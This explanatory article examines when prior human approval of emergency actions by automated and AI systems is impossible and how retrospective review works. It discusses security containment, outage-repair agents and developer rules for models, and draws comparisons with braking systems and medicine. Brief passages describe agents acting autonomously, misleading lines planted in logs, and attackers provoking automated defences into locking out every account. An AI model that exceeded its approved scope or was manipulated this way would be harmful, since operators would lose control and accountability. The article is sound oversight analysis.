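# Retrospective human review of emergency AI actions

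## What is retrospective review, and when is prior approval impossible?

In a retrospective review, a person or body examines a particular act after it has happened and can decide what happens as a result. Hospitals, airlines and courts have long practised it, because doctors, pilots and officials sometimes have to act before anyone can authorise them. It now also applies to automated systems that take emergency actions, some of which use artificial intelligence (AI). An emergency action is one taken at once because waiting would let serious harm happen or grow. Many of these actions are taken without prior approval, so the only human check on each one comes afterwards.

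Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. ransomware on an office computer starts encrypting the files on a shared drive so that attackers can offer to sell the victim the key. Security software detects the pattern and disconnects the computer from the network without anyone approving or watching. At eight, an analyst reads the log and has to decide whether the computer stays disconnected, whether somebody must answer for what happened, and whether the software should do the same thing next time. This example is invented, but products of this kind exist. Microsoft documents an isolation function in its Defender security suite that blocks most of a computer's traffic but keeps the connection to the security services open so that staff can investigate. The isolation expires after a period, or earlier if an operator releases the computer.

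### When the human decision falls

Prior approval requires a person or body to approve a particular act before the system carries it out. In live supervision, a person watches the system act and can stop it, but need not approve each act. In retrospective review, people make their decision about an act after the system has carried it out, as the analyst does at eight o'clock. Advance limits are rules that people set beforehand on which emergency actions a system may take, on what evidence, how widely and for how long. An example is a setting that lets the software isolate workstations but no servers.

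Much of the literature instead uses the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace these terms with a causal test. An approver is a gate, because the process yields no decision without the approver's contribution. A supervisor is a switch, because the process runs by default and the supervisor can divert it. They apply the test to an influential scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale counts this as one more step towards autonomy, but on Baum and Laux's account the human role changes in kind. For example, if the person has fallen asleep, the computer does nothing at level five but acts at level six.

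The same test separates live supervision from later review: whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If a bank holds the day's payments overnight and sends them only after a clerk has checked them, the clerk's check is still live supervision. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency, which is Baum and Laux's example, leaves no time for correction, though a person may have set the sensitivity or the trigger distance in advance.

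Baum and Laux add that periodic review after the fact affects the system's future behaviour but not the decision already made. That fits braking better than isolation, because a braking manoeuvre is over in seconds, while an analyst who lifts an isolation at eight still changes the outcome of that decision. Their remark that the classification depends on how one delimits the process suggests a way to resolve this difference. The analyst is too late to prevent the disconnection at ten past three but can still end the isolation that followed. The review window, the time between the act and the moment when the review's decision takes effect, therefore matters a great deal here, since somebody has lost the use of a computer for five hours if the software was wrong.

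Real systems combine these arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, describes a level of "bounded autonomy" at which people decide beforehand which reversible actions the software may take, can veto actions while it works, and audit a sample afterwards. Auditing a sample is less thorough than reviewing every emergency action, and checking only statistics is less thorough still. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who set objectives and then look at aggregate performance can cover a great many cases but see harm to an individual late.

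### Speed, absence and volume

Sometimes harm occurs faster than a person can respond. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel-injection control, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise live. More staff or better-trained staff would not help.

In other cases a person could respond in time, but nobody with authority can be reached. The security company Sophos (2026) analysed 661 incidents its teams had handled and reported that attackers launched 88 per cent of ransomware payloads outside business hours. Attackers who struck at random would come fairly close to that figure, since 76 per cent of all hours fall outside a forty-hour week. Whether or not attackers choose these hours deliberately, most of these attacks arrive when an ordinary office is empty.

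An AI system that cannot reach a human for approval is not automatically permitted to act. For example, an earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons covered unmanned platforms that lose contact with their operators. It prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on those platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Whether a system should act or wait depends on which would do more harm, and somebody has to decide that beforehand, when setting the system's limits.

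Prior approval can also be impossible because there are too many actions to review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that as AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own to pursue a goal) carry out longer chains of action, it "becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". If *c* cases arrive in an hour and each needs *m* minutes of attention, approval requires *c* × *m* / 60 people working without a break. Forty cases an hour at one minute each take up two-thirds of one person's time. Twelve hundred an hour at three minutes each require sixty people.

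Although people cannot approve every action in advance, they can still approve particular ones. The same document calls for human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should match to the risk and reversibility of the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which an agent may read low-risk data with only a log entry but needs the owner's approval for payments, deletions and changes of permission. The paper also notes that nobody has worked out how often an agent should ask. Owners who get too many prompts approve them mechanically, but if there are too few, a prompt can come after an irreversible step.

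Speed and volume are often combined problems. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive now in force, exempts certain defensive weapons from a special senior review before development and fielding. These include operator-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed platforms from "time-critical or saturation attacks" by engaging materiel targets. A saturation attack sends more at the defenders than they can handle at once. A crew that could deal with one missile in the time available cannot deal with twenty, because there is too little time for each.

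### A time budget

Approval fits when five steps together take less time than the harm needs:

*detect + alert + read + decide + act < T*

Here *T* is the time from the first sign of trouble until serious harm has happened or can no longer be stopped. Microsoft has published a case with measured times for the automated steps. At QNET, a direct-selling company, an attacker was using a legitimate Windows program to fetch malicious code, but no files were encrypted. Defender raised its first alerts at 09:23:20, selected isolation at 09:25:02, began it at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alerts. In the table below, the times for detecting and acting come from that case, and the times for the human steps are illustrative assumptions.

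| Step | Software alone | Analyst on shift | Analyst on call, asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm | 102 s | 102 s | 102 s |
| Alert reaches a person | none | 30 s | 10 min |
| Read the evidence | none | 2 min | 2 min |
| Decide | none | 1 min | 1 min |
| Act | 26 s | 26 s | 26 s |
| Total | 2 min 8 s | 5 min 38 s | 15 min 8 s |

If the harm needs four minutes, only the software is in time. If it needs ten, an analyst on shift can approve the isolation and a sleeping one cannot. If it needs an hour, even the sleeping analyst can approve it, and an organisation that lets the software act alone has some other reason for doing so. (If it needs one minute, nobody is in time, the software included.)

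The answer therefore depends on *T*, the quantity people know least about. Microsoft, which sells the software, argues that the delay of a human in the loop "could have been the difference" between a contained incident and stolen credentials. It may well be right, but it doesn't estimate how much longer the attacker needed. The 128-second figure measures the software's speed, so it doesn't show whether a person would have been too late.

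*T* also depends on how early the system detects the intruder. In Sophos's cases, intruders took 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the server that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network, and spent a median of three days inside before discovery. Software that spots an intruder in the first hour leaves ample time to telephone someone, but if it spots the intruder only when files start to change, it leaves minutes. So there may be no time to ask on the night of an attack because nobody improved detection in the months before.

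Reducing the reading and deciding to a click would also make approval fit almost any time limit, but it would be cheating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats approval as little more than a formality unless the approver has evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the result. An analyst with five seconds and a green button has the authority and perhaps a way to change the result, but no time and so in effect no evidence. For practical purposes, approval is impossible in that case too, even if the log records a yes.

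### Impossible or merely inconvenient

Prior approval can be impossible because the action must happen too quickly, because no approver is available, or because too many actions need approval. If the problem is speed, there is usually no remedy at the moment of action. If no approver is available, an organization can pay someone to be on duty; Sophos recommends round-the-clock monitoring, either in-house or outsourced. If too many actions need approval, the organization can add approvers or require approval for fewer actions.

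In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a case in which prior approval is impractical but possible. An AI agent manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. They argue that having her approve each one would defeat the autonomy for which she deployed the agent. That is a good reason not to ask her, but she could still read every message, as research leaders did until recently, though she would then gain nothing from the agent. A routine reply is also not an emergency. The case supports advance limits and later inspection, as Baum and colleagues intend, but it does not support a claim that prior approval was impossible.

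Prior approval could fairly be called impossible if no approver with proper authority, in an organisation staffed sensibly for the risk, could have given a considered answer before the harm. Otherwise, it was only inconvenient. The organisation may still have been right to act without approval, since a small firm can hardly keep a night shift for an emergency that comes once in ten years, but it should then defend the choice as giving up some control to save money. The law sometimes requires impossibility, as the EU's AI Act does for police who begin live facial recognition before they have authorisation.

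### What a person can still do afterwards

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, works before or during the act, and aims to prevent failure. Oversight works after the act or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. By this definition, advance limits and prior approval are control, and retrospective review is oversight. They also point out that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. For example, an analyst may find at eight o'clock that the software isolates machines on thin evidence, but somebody must change the threshold to prevent further mistakes.

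Other writers use the terms differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count it as oversight when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient before it does harm. Manheim and Homewood would probably treat this as oversight that triggers a control. They also concede that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with an inspector at the end can be described as a machine under outside oversight or as a single process that includes a human. The distinction between preventing an act and examining it holds whichever label is used, because it rests on the order of events, and a review at eight cannot prevent a user's wrongful isolation at ten past three.

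The review still has three jobs. The first is to decide whether the act's continuing effects may stand, and allowing them to stand is called ratification. According to Microsoft, staff who have finished investigating can reverse a containment in Defender by finding it in the list of past actions and choosing "Undo". Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that discovers a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. Reviewers can do this job only while there are effects left to reverse and the drawbacks of reversing them are acceptable, so there is nothing to ratify after emergency braking.

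The review also holds people to account. The software cannot answer for anything, so whoever switched it on and set its limits has to. Baum and colleagues defend a demanding version of this, which they call strict moral answerability. In their view, the person who set the limits owes an account of what the system did, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Owing an account is less than bearing blame, and a good account may end the matter. They consider moral luck as an objection, which has some force because two managers may choose identical settings and only one of them may have a bad outcome to explain.

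Finally, reviewers can use their findings to have the system changed before it acts again. Gaube and colleagues distinguish "real-time" oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system or change the work around it. Systemic oversight usually draws on many cases, so a reviewer with only one should be careful about how much to change. The findings may also help other firms, and Manheim and Homewood list warning them as one use of review after a failure that nobody prevented.

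An action can be judged well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose the program that was encrypting files turns out to be a new backup tool. The isolation should not stand, so the analyst releases the computer. But if the evidence was strong and the limits were sensible, nobody did anything wrong, and perhaps nothing needs to change. Microsoft puts the precision of its containment actions at 99 per cent or higher. At exactly 99 per cent, one containment in a hundred hits something harmless, and a customer who knew that figure accepted those errors in advance. Raising the threshold after each such error would let more real attacks through.

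Now suppose the attack was real, but the computer printed the medicine labels for a hospital ward, and the manager responsible knew this and had not planned for it. Microsoft lets customers exclude particular devices from automatic containment, though it advises against this, and keep chosen services running during an isolation. The evidence justified the isolation, which may have to stay in place until the machine is clean, but the manager is still accountable for the failure to plan.

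Or suppose the software isolated the computer only because of an odd file name, and the computer happened to be infected. The isolation stands, and no user has a grievance. But the detector is bad, and the next file it flags for an odd name will probably be harmless. A reviewer who only wrote "justified" in the log would leave the detector running.

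## Which AI systems act first and are reviewed afterwards today?

### Security containment

Microsoft has documented how Defender, the security suite in the QNET case, handles a containment from the first signal to the release. The part that acts on its own, automatic attack disruption, collects signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. It joins related signals into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts under the attacker's control, and acts on them. Microsoft reports that at QNET, two detection engines flagged the same computer within one second. The software then found only one affected machine and no sign that the attacker had moved to others, and selected isolation.

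Microsoft lists several responses that Defender can take, including isolation. When Defender isolates a computer, the computer cuts its own connections. When Defender contains one, the other protected computers block communication with it, so containment also works on a machine without Defender. Defender can also suspend a user's account or block it only on protected devices. The choice matters to whoever reviews it afterwards, because someone with an isolated laptop can borrow another, but someone with a suspended account can't log in to the borrowed one either.

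Customers set advance limits by assigning each group of devices an automation level. Despite its name, the "Semi" level lets attack disruption act without manual approval, according to Microsoft, and only the "no automated response" level keeps a group out of automatic containment. Other limits are built into the product. Automatic isolation, which Microsoft introduced as a preview in May 2026, covers only workstations. On servers that a whole network depends on, such as the domain controllers that check logins, Defender blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic, according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*.

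Microsoft says Defender's threshold for acting is 99 per cent precision. The company calculates that figure itself from production data, using machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and the judgement of its own experts to decide which of a detector's hits were real attacks. An average can also hide lower precision for some customers. Suppose Defender makes 10,000 containments and gets 100 wrong. If 50 of those errors fall on firms with unusual software that account for only 500 containments, precision for those firms is 90 per cent.

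The security blog post *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (trackr.live, 2026) points out that Microsoft has published no false-positive rate for the deployment as a whole. No independent party appears to have measured one either. Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode, where they record hits without acting on them, and then releases them gradually. This is a sensible precaution, but customers cannot check the results themselves.

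After a containment, the analyst sees a yellow banner on the incident page, an attack disruption tag and a diagram that marks each suspended user and contained device. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the analyst can release a device or account by clicking on it. Microsoft requires anyone isolating or releasing a device to have a role with permission for active remediation and access to that device's group.

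Releasing an isolated computer can take more than a click. Microsoft warns that computers behind certain web proxies might not recover from full isolation, and that a computer sending all its traffic through a virtual private network also loses contact with Defender's cloud service when isolated. A script can force the release of a computer that stops responding, but it works only on some versions of Windows and on one named device, and it expires after three days. Someone presumably has to carry the script to the computer, which is off the network. Protective actions can also be reversed too early. Microsoft cautions that if a customer runs a program to keep all current employees' accounts active, the program could reactivate an account that Defender has just suspended, in the middle of the attack and before anyone has reviewed the suspension.

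In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Defender by running 20 simulated attacks on a network of eight machines they had built, with its automatic response left at the default of full automation. Both work at Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack software they used. They could not see why Defender made individual containment decisions, because Microsoft does not expose the classifier that makes them. In 15 cases the attack software recorded that something had stopped it from running a program. Defender's event data contained a matching block for 13 of these and nothing for the other two, so a reviewer who relied on those data alone would have missed two interventions.

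Defender also behaved differently on different days under the same settings. In the test of 18 May, it blocked 111 attempts by accounts it had contained. Two days later, on the same network, it blocked 991. Prinos and Brush attribute such variation to changes in how Microsoft's software behaves, but they also found far fewer blocks once they began clearing old alerts between runs, so alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain part of the jump. The figures are counts of blocked attempts, and one containment can produce hundreds. They don't measure how often Defender contains the wrong account, which the study did not set out to examine.

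Sometimes the people on duty don't know that the software has acted. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts began their review without knowing that Defender had done this, mistook the restrictions for signs that the attack was spreading, and called in the security leadership before someone worked out the cause.

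*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper at the SANS Institute, a security training body, argues that attackers could provoke an automatic defence into locking out the organisation it protects. Such an attack amounts to a false claim of urgency. CSO Online reports that in Enriquez's test network of 18 accounts, the automatic response disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's. This was one laboratory set-up, and Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but advised customers to keep the feature on. The claim that "all actions can be undone" holds only if someone with the right role can log in to undo them.

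### Agents that repair outages

When a website slows down or a server runs out of memory, the engineer on call usually restarts something or adds capacity. Cloud companies now sell AI agents that do this. Customers can run Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent in two modes. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a repair and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it carries out the repair and reports what it did.

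Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. Microsoft explains that the agent sends emails and posts messages to colleagues without approval, unless the customer adds further controls. An email to the wrong people may be much harder to undo than the restart in Microsoft's example, which needs approval and might cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

In both modes, the agent never runs delete or remove commands, and Microsoft blocks commands to the vault that stores passwords and keys. By default the agent can only read, so a customer has to grant it permission before it can change anything. Without that permission, even an agent in Autonomous mode has to ask a person for temporary access and wait for an answer. Administrators can also write rules that take precedence over the modes. Such a rule can override even a general prohibition, and Microsoft logs each override.

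In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. According to its current documentation, the agent as a whole still defaults to Review, but incident response plans default to Autonomous, and a plan's setting overrides the agent's. On the same page, Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on production systems, the ones customers use. So if an engineer writes a plan for a production system, grants the necessary permissions and leaves the mode unchanged, the agent handles those incidents in Autonomous mode despite that recommendation.

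Microsoft advises starting in Review, watching for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of repair that staff consistently approve. This is better than guessing, but consistent approval can mean either that the proposals were good or that nobody was reading them. Checking what happened after a sample of the approved repairs would help to tell which. A few weeks will also include few of the rare failures for which an emergency power matters most.

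Microsoft illustrates the agent with an invented incident at 3:47 a.m., "while you sleep". A production service triggers an alert for high memory use. The agent finds that memory has reached 94 per cent, that nobody has deployed new code recently, and that a restart solved a similar problem before. It then proposes a restart, which "you" approve, although the example describes you as asleep. In Autonomous mode the agent would restart the service at once.

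Memory had been climbing since 1:30, more than two hours before the alert. An alarm at two o'clock would have given the agent time to wake somebody and that person time to decide whether to approve the restart. It may be reasonable for the organisation to accept a minute's downtime so that its engineers can sleep, but then it is forgoing prior approval for convenience. A restart also clears the memory whose contents might have explained the fault, unless somebody saves a copy first.

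For later review, Microsoft records which agent acted, the exact operation, the time, the diagnosis that prompted it, and whether it succeeded. The agent itself checks whether the repair worked. Microsoft lists no field for a human reviewer's conclusion, so customers who want to track which repairs a person has approved afterwards will have to keep a separate record. Microsoft's pages on the agent don't give a rate of mistaken or harmful repairs, and no independent evaluation of the agent appears to exist.

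Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a competing agent on stricter terms. AWS says the agent finds the cause of an incident and supplies a plan with steps to fix it, check the fix and reverse the change if necessary. An engineer at the cloud consultancy Classmethod tried it in August 2026 and reported in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* that an operator had to approve every change. The agent then had permission only for the approved operations, and it could not make changes outside its supported list. One engineer's trial is little evidence of how well the repairs work, but it shows that a company can sell outage repair with prior approval for every change. Microsoft's autonomous mode therefore reflects a preference about speed and staffing more than anything the job requires.

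### Sorting actions by reversibility

Both cloud companies draw the line between asking and acting product by product. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a general scheme for AI agents in the security teams of financial firms. It has three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers reversible work such as looking up a suspicious address or summarising an alert. The agent does this alone.
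- Tier 2 covers actions of medium impact, including reversible containment. An analyst has to countersign.
- Tier 3 covers actions that are hard to reverse, affect customers, bind the firm towards a regulator, or contain a threat at the price of side effects. A named person has to approve and record a justification.

The table compares this scheme with what the products do. The tiers were designed for security work, so placing outage repairs in them is an extrapolation.

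| Action | Current product | Under the proposed tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs or settings | Azure agent does it at once | Agent alone |
| Isolate a workstation | Defender does it at once | Countersignature, or named approval if there are side effects |
| Restart a production service | Azure agent asks in Review mode, acts in Autonomous mode | Named approval if customers notice |
| Delete a cloud resource | Azure agent never does it | Named approval |

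The main disagreement is over whether AI systems should need approval for isolation. Microsoft treats the fact that isolation can be undone as a reason to act without asking, while Fatouros and colleagues want a person to sign off even on reversible containment. Their scheme would have stopped Defender from acting alone at QNET.

Fatouros and colleagues give an example that shows how waiting for a signature can do harm. An email, apparently from a client, requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent flags a suspected impostor with a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment, which they class as a reversible action. The case goes to tier 2, and the workflow halts until an analyst countersigns. If the bank would otherwise send the money within the hour and the analyst is asleep, the money goes out. The analyst could easily have lifted a hold in the morning, but a transfer to a fraudster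 is often impossible to recover.

The tiers take account of the kind of action, its severity, the agent's confidence and whether the action is reversible. They don't account for how soon harm would occur or whether the consequences of waiting are reversible, which are the decisive factors in an emergency. If they did, holding the payment would move to the first tier at night and could stay in the second while an analyst was on shift. The scheme has an evaluation plan but has not yet been tested, so nobody knows how often it would delay a necessary containment.

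### Automatic emergency braking

When a car is about to hit another, there is no time for a human to approve emergency braking first. UN Regulation No. 152, which sets requirements for emergency braking in cars in Europe and a number of other countries, normally requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the car brakes. The driver must also be able to interrupt the braking through a deliberate act, such as pressing the accelerator hard. This is formally live supervision, but 0.8 seconds is hardly longer than an alert driver needs to move a foot. The override is more useful to a driver who has already seen the obstacle and is steering around it.

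No one reviews each activation of emergency braking afterwards either, as the analyst does with an isolated computer. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance that steers and controls speed continuously. Emergency braking on its own falls outside this requirement because it intervenes only for a moment. The regulator hears about false braking mainly from drivers' complaints and from the claims and defect data that manufacturers submit. In 2022 it opened an investigation into Honda cars after owners complained that the cars had braked with nothing in the way.

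This kind of review can change the system, but it comes too late to change the action being reviewed. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could set off false collision warnings or unexpected braking, and it corrected the fault with another update. Drivers whose cars had braked for no reason received the corrected software, but no ruling on their individual incidents.

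Unlike the security and outage products, automatic braking has independent evidence that acting first does good on the whole. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared crash records and found roughly half as many front-to-rear crashes among cars with automatic braking as among similar cars without it. A benefit that large across a fleet reduces the need to justify each activation. A maker of containment software that wanted the same latitude would have to let someone outside the company count its errors and successes.

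### What developers tell their models

Unlike a braking system, which does one thing, a general AI agent may meet an emergency that nobody listed in advance, and its developer's written rules then partly govern its choice. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can add a lot of time to a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking someone a question or making its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working. However, Anthropic considers pausing for confirmation most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

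OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI asks models to stay within an agreed scope, keep side effects small, and check with the user before taking steps with serious or uncertain consequences.

These rules work well when waiting is safe, but they help less when acting and waiting could both do harm. For example, isolating the infected computer that prints medicine labels for a hospital ward may be destructive, but so may leaving it connected, and a preference for reversible steps doesn't settle which harm to risk. An operator who expects such cases would do better to decide in advance what the agent should do, and tell it.

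Asking a model not to delete things is also a weaker safeguard than making deletion impossible. Microsoft designs its outage agent on the assumption that it "will eventually do the wrong thing", whether because someone has planted a misleading line in a log or because of its own error. Neither an instruction nor a safeguard that the agent can alter guarantees that it will do what it should. The block on delete commands works even when the model has misjudged the situation, as long as the agent cannot alter it. A developer's written rules are evidence of what the developer wants, but only tests can show how often a model complies.

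### Crisis alerts by chat services

In some emergencies that seem just as urgent, a person reviews the case before anyone acts. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. When its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress, a small, specially trained team reviews the case before the company alerts the parents. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a similar process for adults who appear to be planning to harm others, in which human reviewers decide whether a threat is serious and imminent enough to refer to the police.

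OpenAI has reason to be cautious about letting software send alerts itself, even though a suicidal teenager may have less time than a company under cyberattack. A mistaken alert can do much more harm than wrongly isolating a computer. A parent can't be made to forget a message about a child's private conversation, and a false report to the police can bring armed officers to someone's door.

The volume is manageable too, since people review only the conversations that the software has flagged. To take an invented example, if it flagged 600 an hour and each took ten minutes to read, the service would need a hundred reviewers at work at any time. A large company can afford that, though it is expensive, so prior approval is possible here but not for braking. Whether it is quick enough depends on how long flagged conversations wait for a reviewer and whether the team works through the night. OpenAI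 has acknowledged that it will sometimes raise a false alarm. No independent evaluation appears to have measured how often that happens or how many alerts have come too late.

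## How does medicine review emergency actions taken without approval?

Hospitals review emergency actions taken by both machines and people. Some patients have an implant that shocks the heart without anyone's approval, and doctors and nurses may skip a required check if the patient could die while waiting for it.

### Defibrillator shocks

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device placed in the body that monitors the heart and shocks it out of dangerous rhythms. In the worst of these, ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and, without treatment, dies within minutes, so neither the patient nor a doctor can approve the shock beforehand.

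A wire in the heart carries the heart's electrical signal to the ICD, which measures the time between beats. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for longer than a set time, the ICD starts treatment. It may first try pacing, a burst of small pulses that can end a fast rhythm without pain, and then give a shock if that fails. A doctor chooses the rate and the time in advance, which is hard to do well because a fast heartbeat often poses no immediate danger. Exercise can cause a fast heartbeat, as can atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers. Many ICDs therefore also run discriminators, programs that use the signal to work out where a fast rhythm began.

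The ICD stores the electrical trace from around each shock, and a clinician reads it later, at an appointment or through a home monitor. According to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, clinicians call a shock appropriate if it responded to a fast rhythm from the lower chambers that met the programmed criteria. They call any other shock inappropriate, whether the cause was a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, a misread signal or a faulty wire. The reviewer knows the settings and the signal that set off the shock, while Prinos and Brush had no comparable information about Defender's decisions.

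Inappropriate shocks turned out to be common. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that 13 per cent of 719 patients analysed from MADIT-II, a trial of preventive ICDs in heart attack survivors, had at least one inappropriate shock within two years. The same review gives newer figures of 8.7 per cent at one year and 16.9 per cent at five years in the EFFORTLESS study, and about 10 and 15 per cent in the PRAETORIAN study. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* puts the rate under modern programming at 7 per cent over four years. Patients and devices differed between these studies, so the figures don't form a trend. The rate can be higher in children, and *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* estimates that about a third of those who received an ICD after a dangerous rhythm had an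 inappropriate shock within five years.

All these percentages are shares of patients, whereas Microsoft's 99 per cent precision for Defender is a share of actions, so the two can't be compared directly. In the ICD figures, a patient with one wrong shock out of ten counts the same as a patient whose only shock was wrong.

Reviewers also learned what caused the shocks by sorting them. In MADIT-II, atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from above the lower chambers accounted for more than 80 per cent of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Patients who received inappropriate shocks had about twice the risk of dying. A failing heart may cause both the shocks and the deaths, so the higher risk doesn't prove that the shocks killed them. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable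 Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* cites research in which appropriate shocks were also associated with higher mortality. In another comparison, by Kleemann and colleagues, patients with repeated shocks from atrial fibrillation had a worse outlook, while patients with shocks from a faulty wire did not. If the current did the damage, shocks from a faulty wire should be about as harmful.

Case review could not settle this because shocks were not assigned at random. The MADIT-RIT trial of 2012 came closer by randomly assigning 1,500 patients with new preventive ICDs to three kinds of programming (American College of Cardiology, *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming*, 2012). The table gives the delay before treatment in the two heart-rate ranges where the programmes differed most clearly.

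| Beats per minute | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500 patients) | Delayed (486 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |

Both new programmes reduced inappropriate treatment, which includes pacing as well as shocks. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that patients with the higher threshold also had a lower risk of death than those with conventional programming and did not faint significantly more often. Doctors had chosen low thresholds and short delays because they thought only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death. In terms of the time budget, they had assumed that *T* was very short. But many fast rhythms from the lower chambers end by themselves, and an extra minute gives them time to stop, even though it is rarely enough to reach a doctor.

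The reason fewer patients died is less clear. Two years later, Kutyifa, Olshansky and colleagues wrote in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (2014) that the cause had still not been fully evaluated. The trial is good evidence for the new settings, but weaker evidence that inappropriate shocks had been killing people.

It also showed that reviewing cases one at a time can miss unnecessary shocks. Suppose an ICD shocks a patient out of a fast ventricular rhythm that would have stopped on its own ten seconds later. The rhythm met the programmed criteria, so the reviewer marks the shock as appropriate and cannot tell from the trace that it was unnecessary. Only a comparison between groups with different settings can reveal how many such shocks there are. A company has the same difficulty when it reviews its software's decisions to isolate computers. If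 every isolated computer turns out to be infected, the reviewers will approve every isolation and never learn whether waiting two minutes for an analyst would have been just as safe.

Reviewing single cases is still useful to the patient concerned. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy in paediatric patients for primary vs. secondary prevention* describes 13 inappropriate shocks in nine young patients. Clinicians responded to every one by lengthening the detection time, raising the threshold, strengthening the medication or carrying out a procedure on the heart, although in five cases they never identified the cause. These changes could make another shock less likely, though they could not undo those already delivered. The trials' findings also reach patients slowly, because far more people carry an ICD programmed before the trials than receive a new one each year, and those people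 benefit only if somebody changes their settings.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting patients confirm treatment through a phone app. This could help people who are awake and feel well during a fast heart rhythm. An unconscious patient can't answer, so the ICD would have to deliver treatment if it got no response.

### Emergency use of an unapproved treatment

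Doctors sometimes have a dying patient whose only hope is a drug or device that regulators have not yet approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the patient's consent and prior review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects people in medical research. The FDA allows a narrow exception to each.

The exception to consent appears in section 50.23 of the FDA's regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*. Before using the treatment, the doctor responsible and a second physician who has no part in the investigation must both certify four things in writing:

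- The patient's life is in danger and the situation calls for this treatment.
- The patient cannot communicate or cannot give legally valid consent.
- There is no time to obtain consent from the patient's legal representative.
- No approved or generally recognised treatment offers an equal or better chance of saving the patient's life.

If there is no time even for the second physician, the doctor may decide alone. An uninvolved physician must then review that decision in writing within five working days. Either way, the IRB must receive the documents within five working days of the treatment.

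The eCFR's *Exemptions from IRB requirement* (section 56.104) allows a doctor to use an experimental treatment in an emergency without prior review by an institutional review board (IRB), if the board receives a report within five working days. Any later use at the same institution is subject to IRB review.

The FDA thus lets the second physician review retrospectively only when there is no time for prior review, and that physician considers the same four points either way. Microsoft's outage agent skips approval in Autonomous mode even when an engineer is available. A rule modelled on the FDA's would let the agent act alone only if nobody could answer in time, and would require it to record why.

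The second physician has five working days to write the evaluation, which is a long time for a dying patient. If a doctor gives the drug on a Friday evening, the evaluation can come the following Friday, by which time the patient may have recovered or died. The reviewer cannot withdraw a dose the patient has already received or restore the chance to refuse it. WCG, a company that runs ethics boards, points out that some people with strong beliefs would have refused an experimental product such as an unapproved stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open, though most patients would presumably be glad of it.

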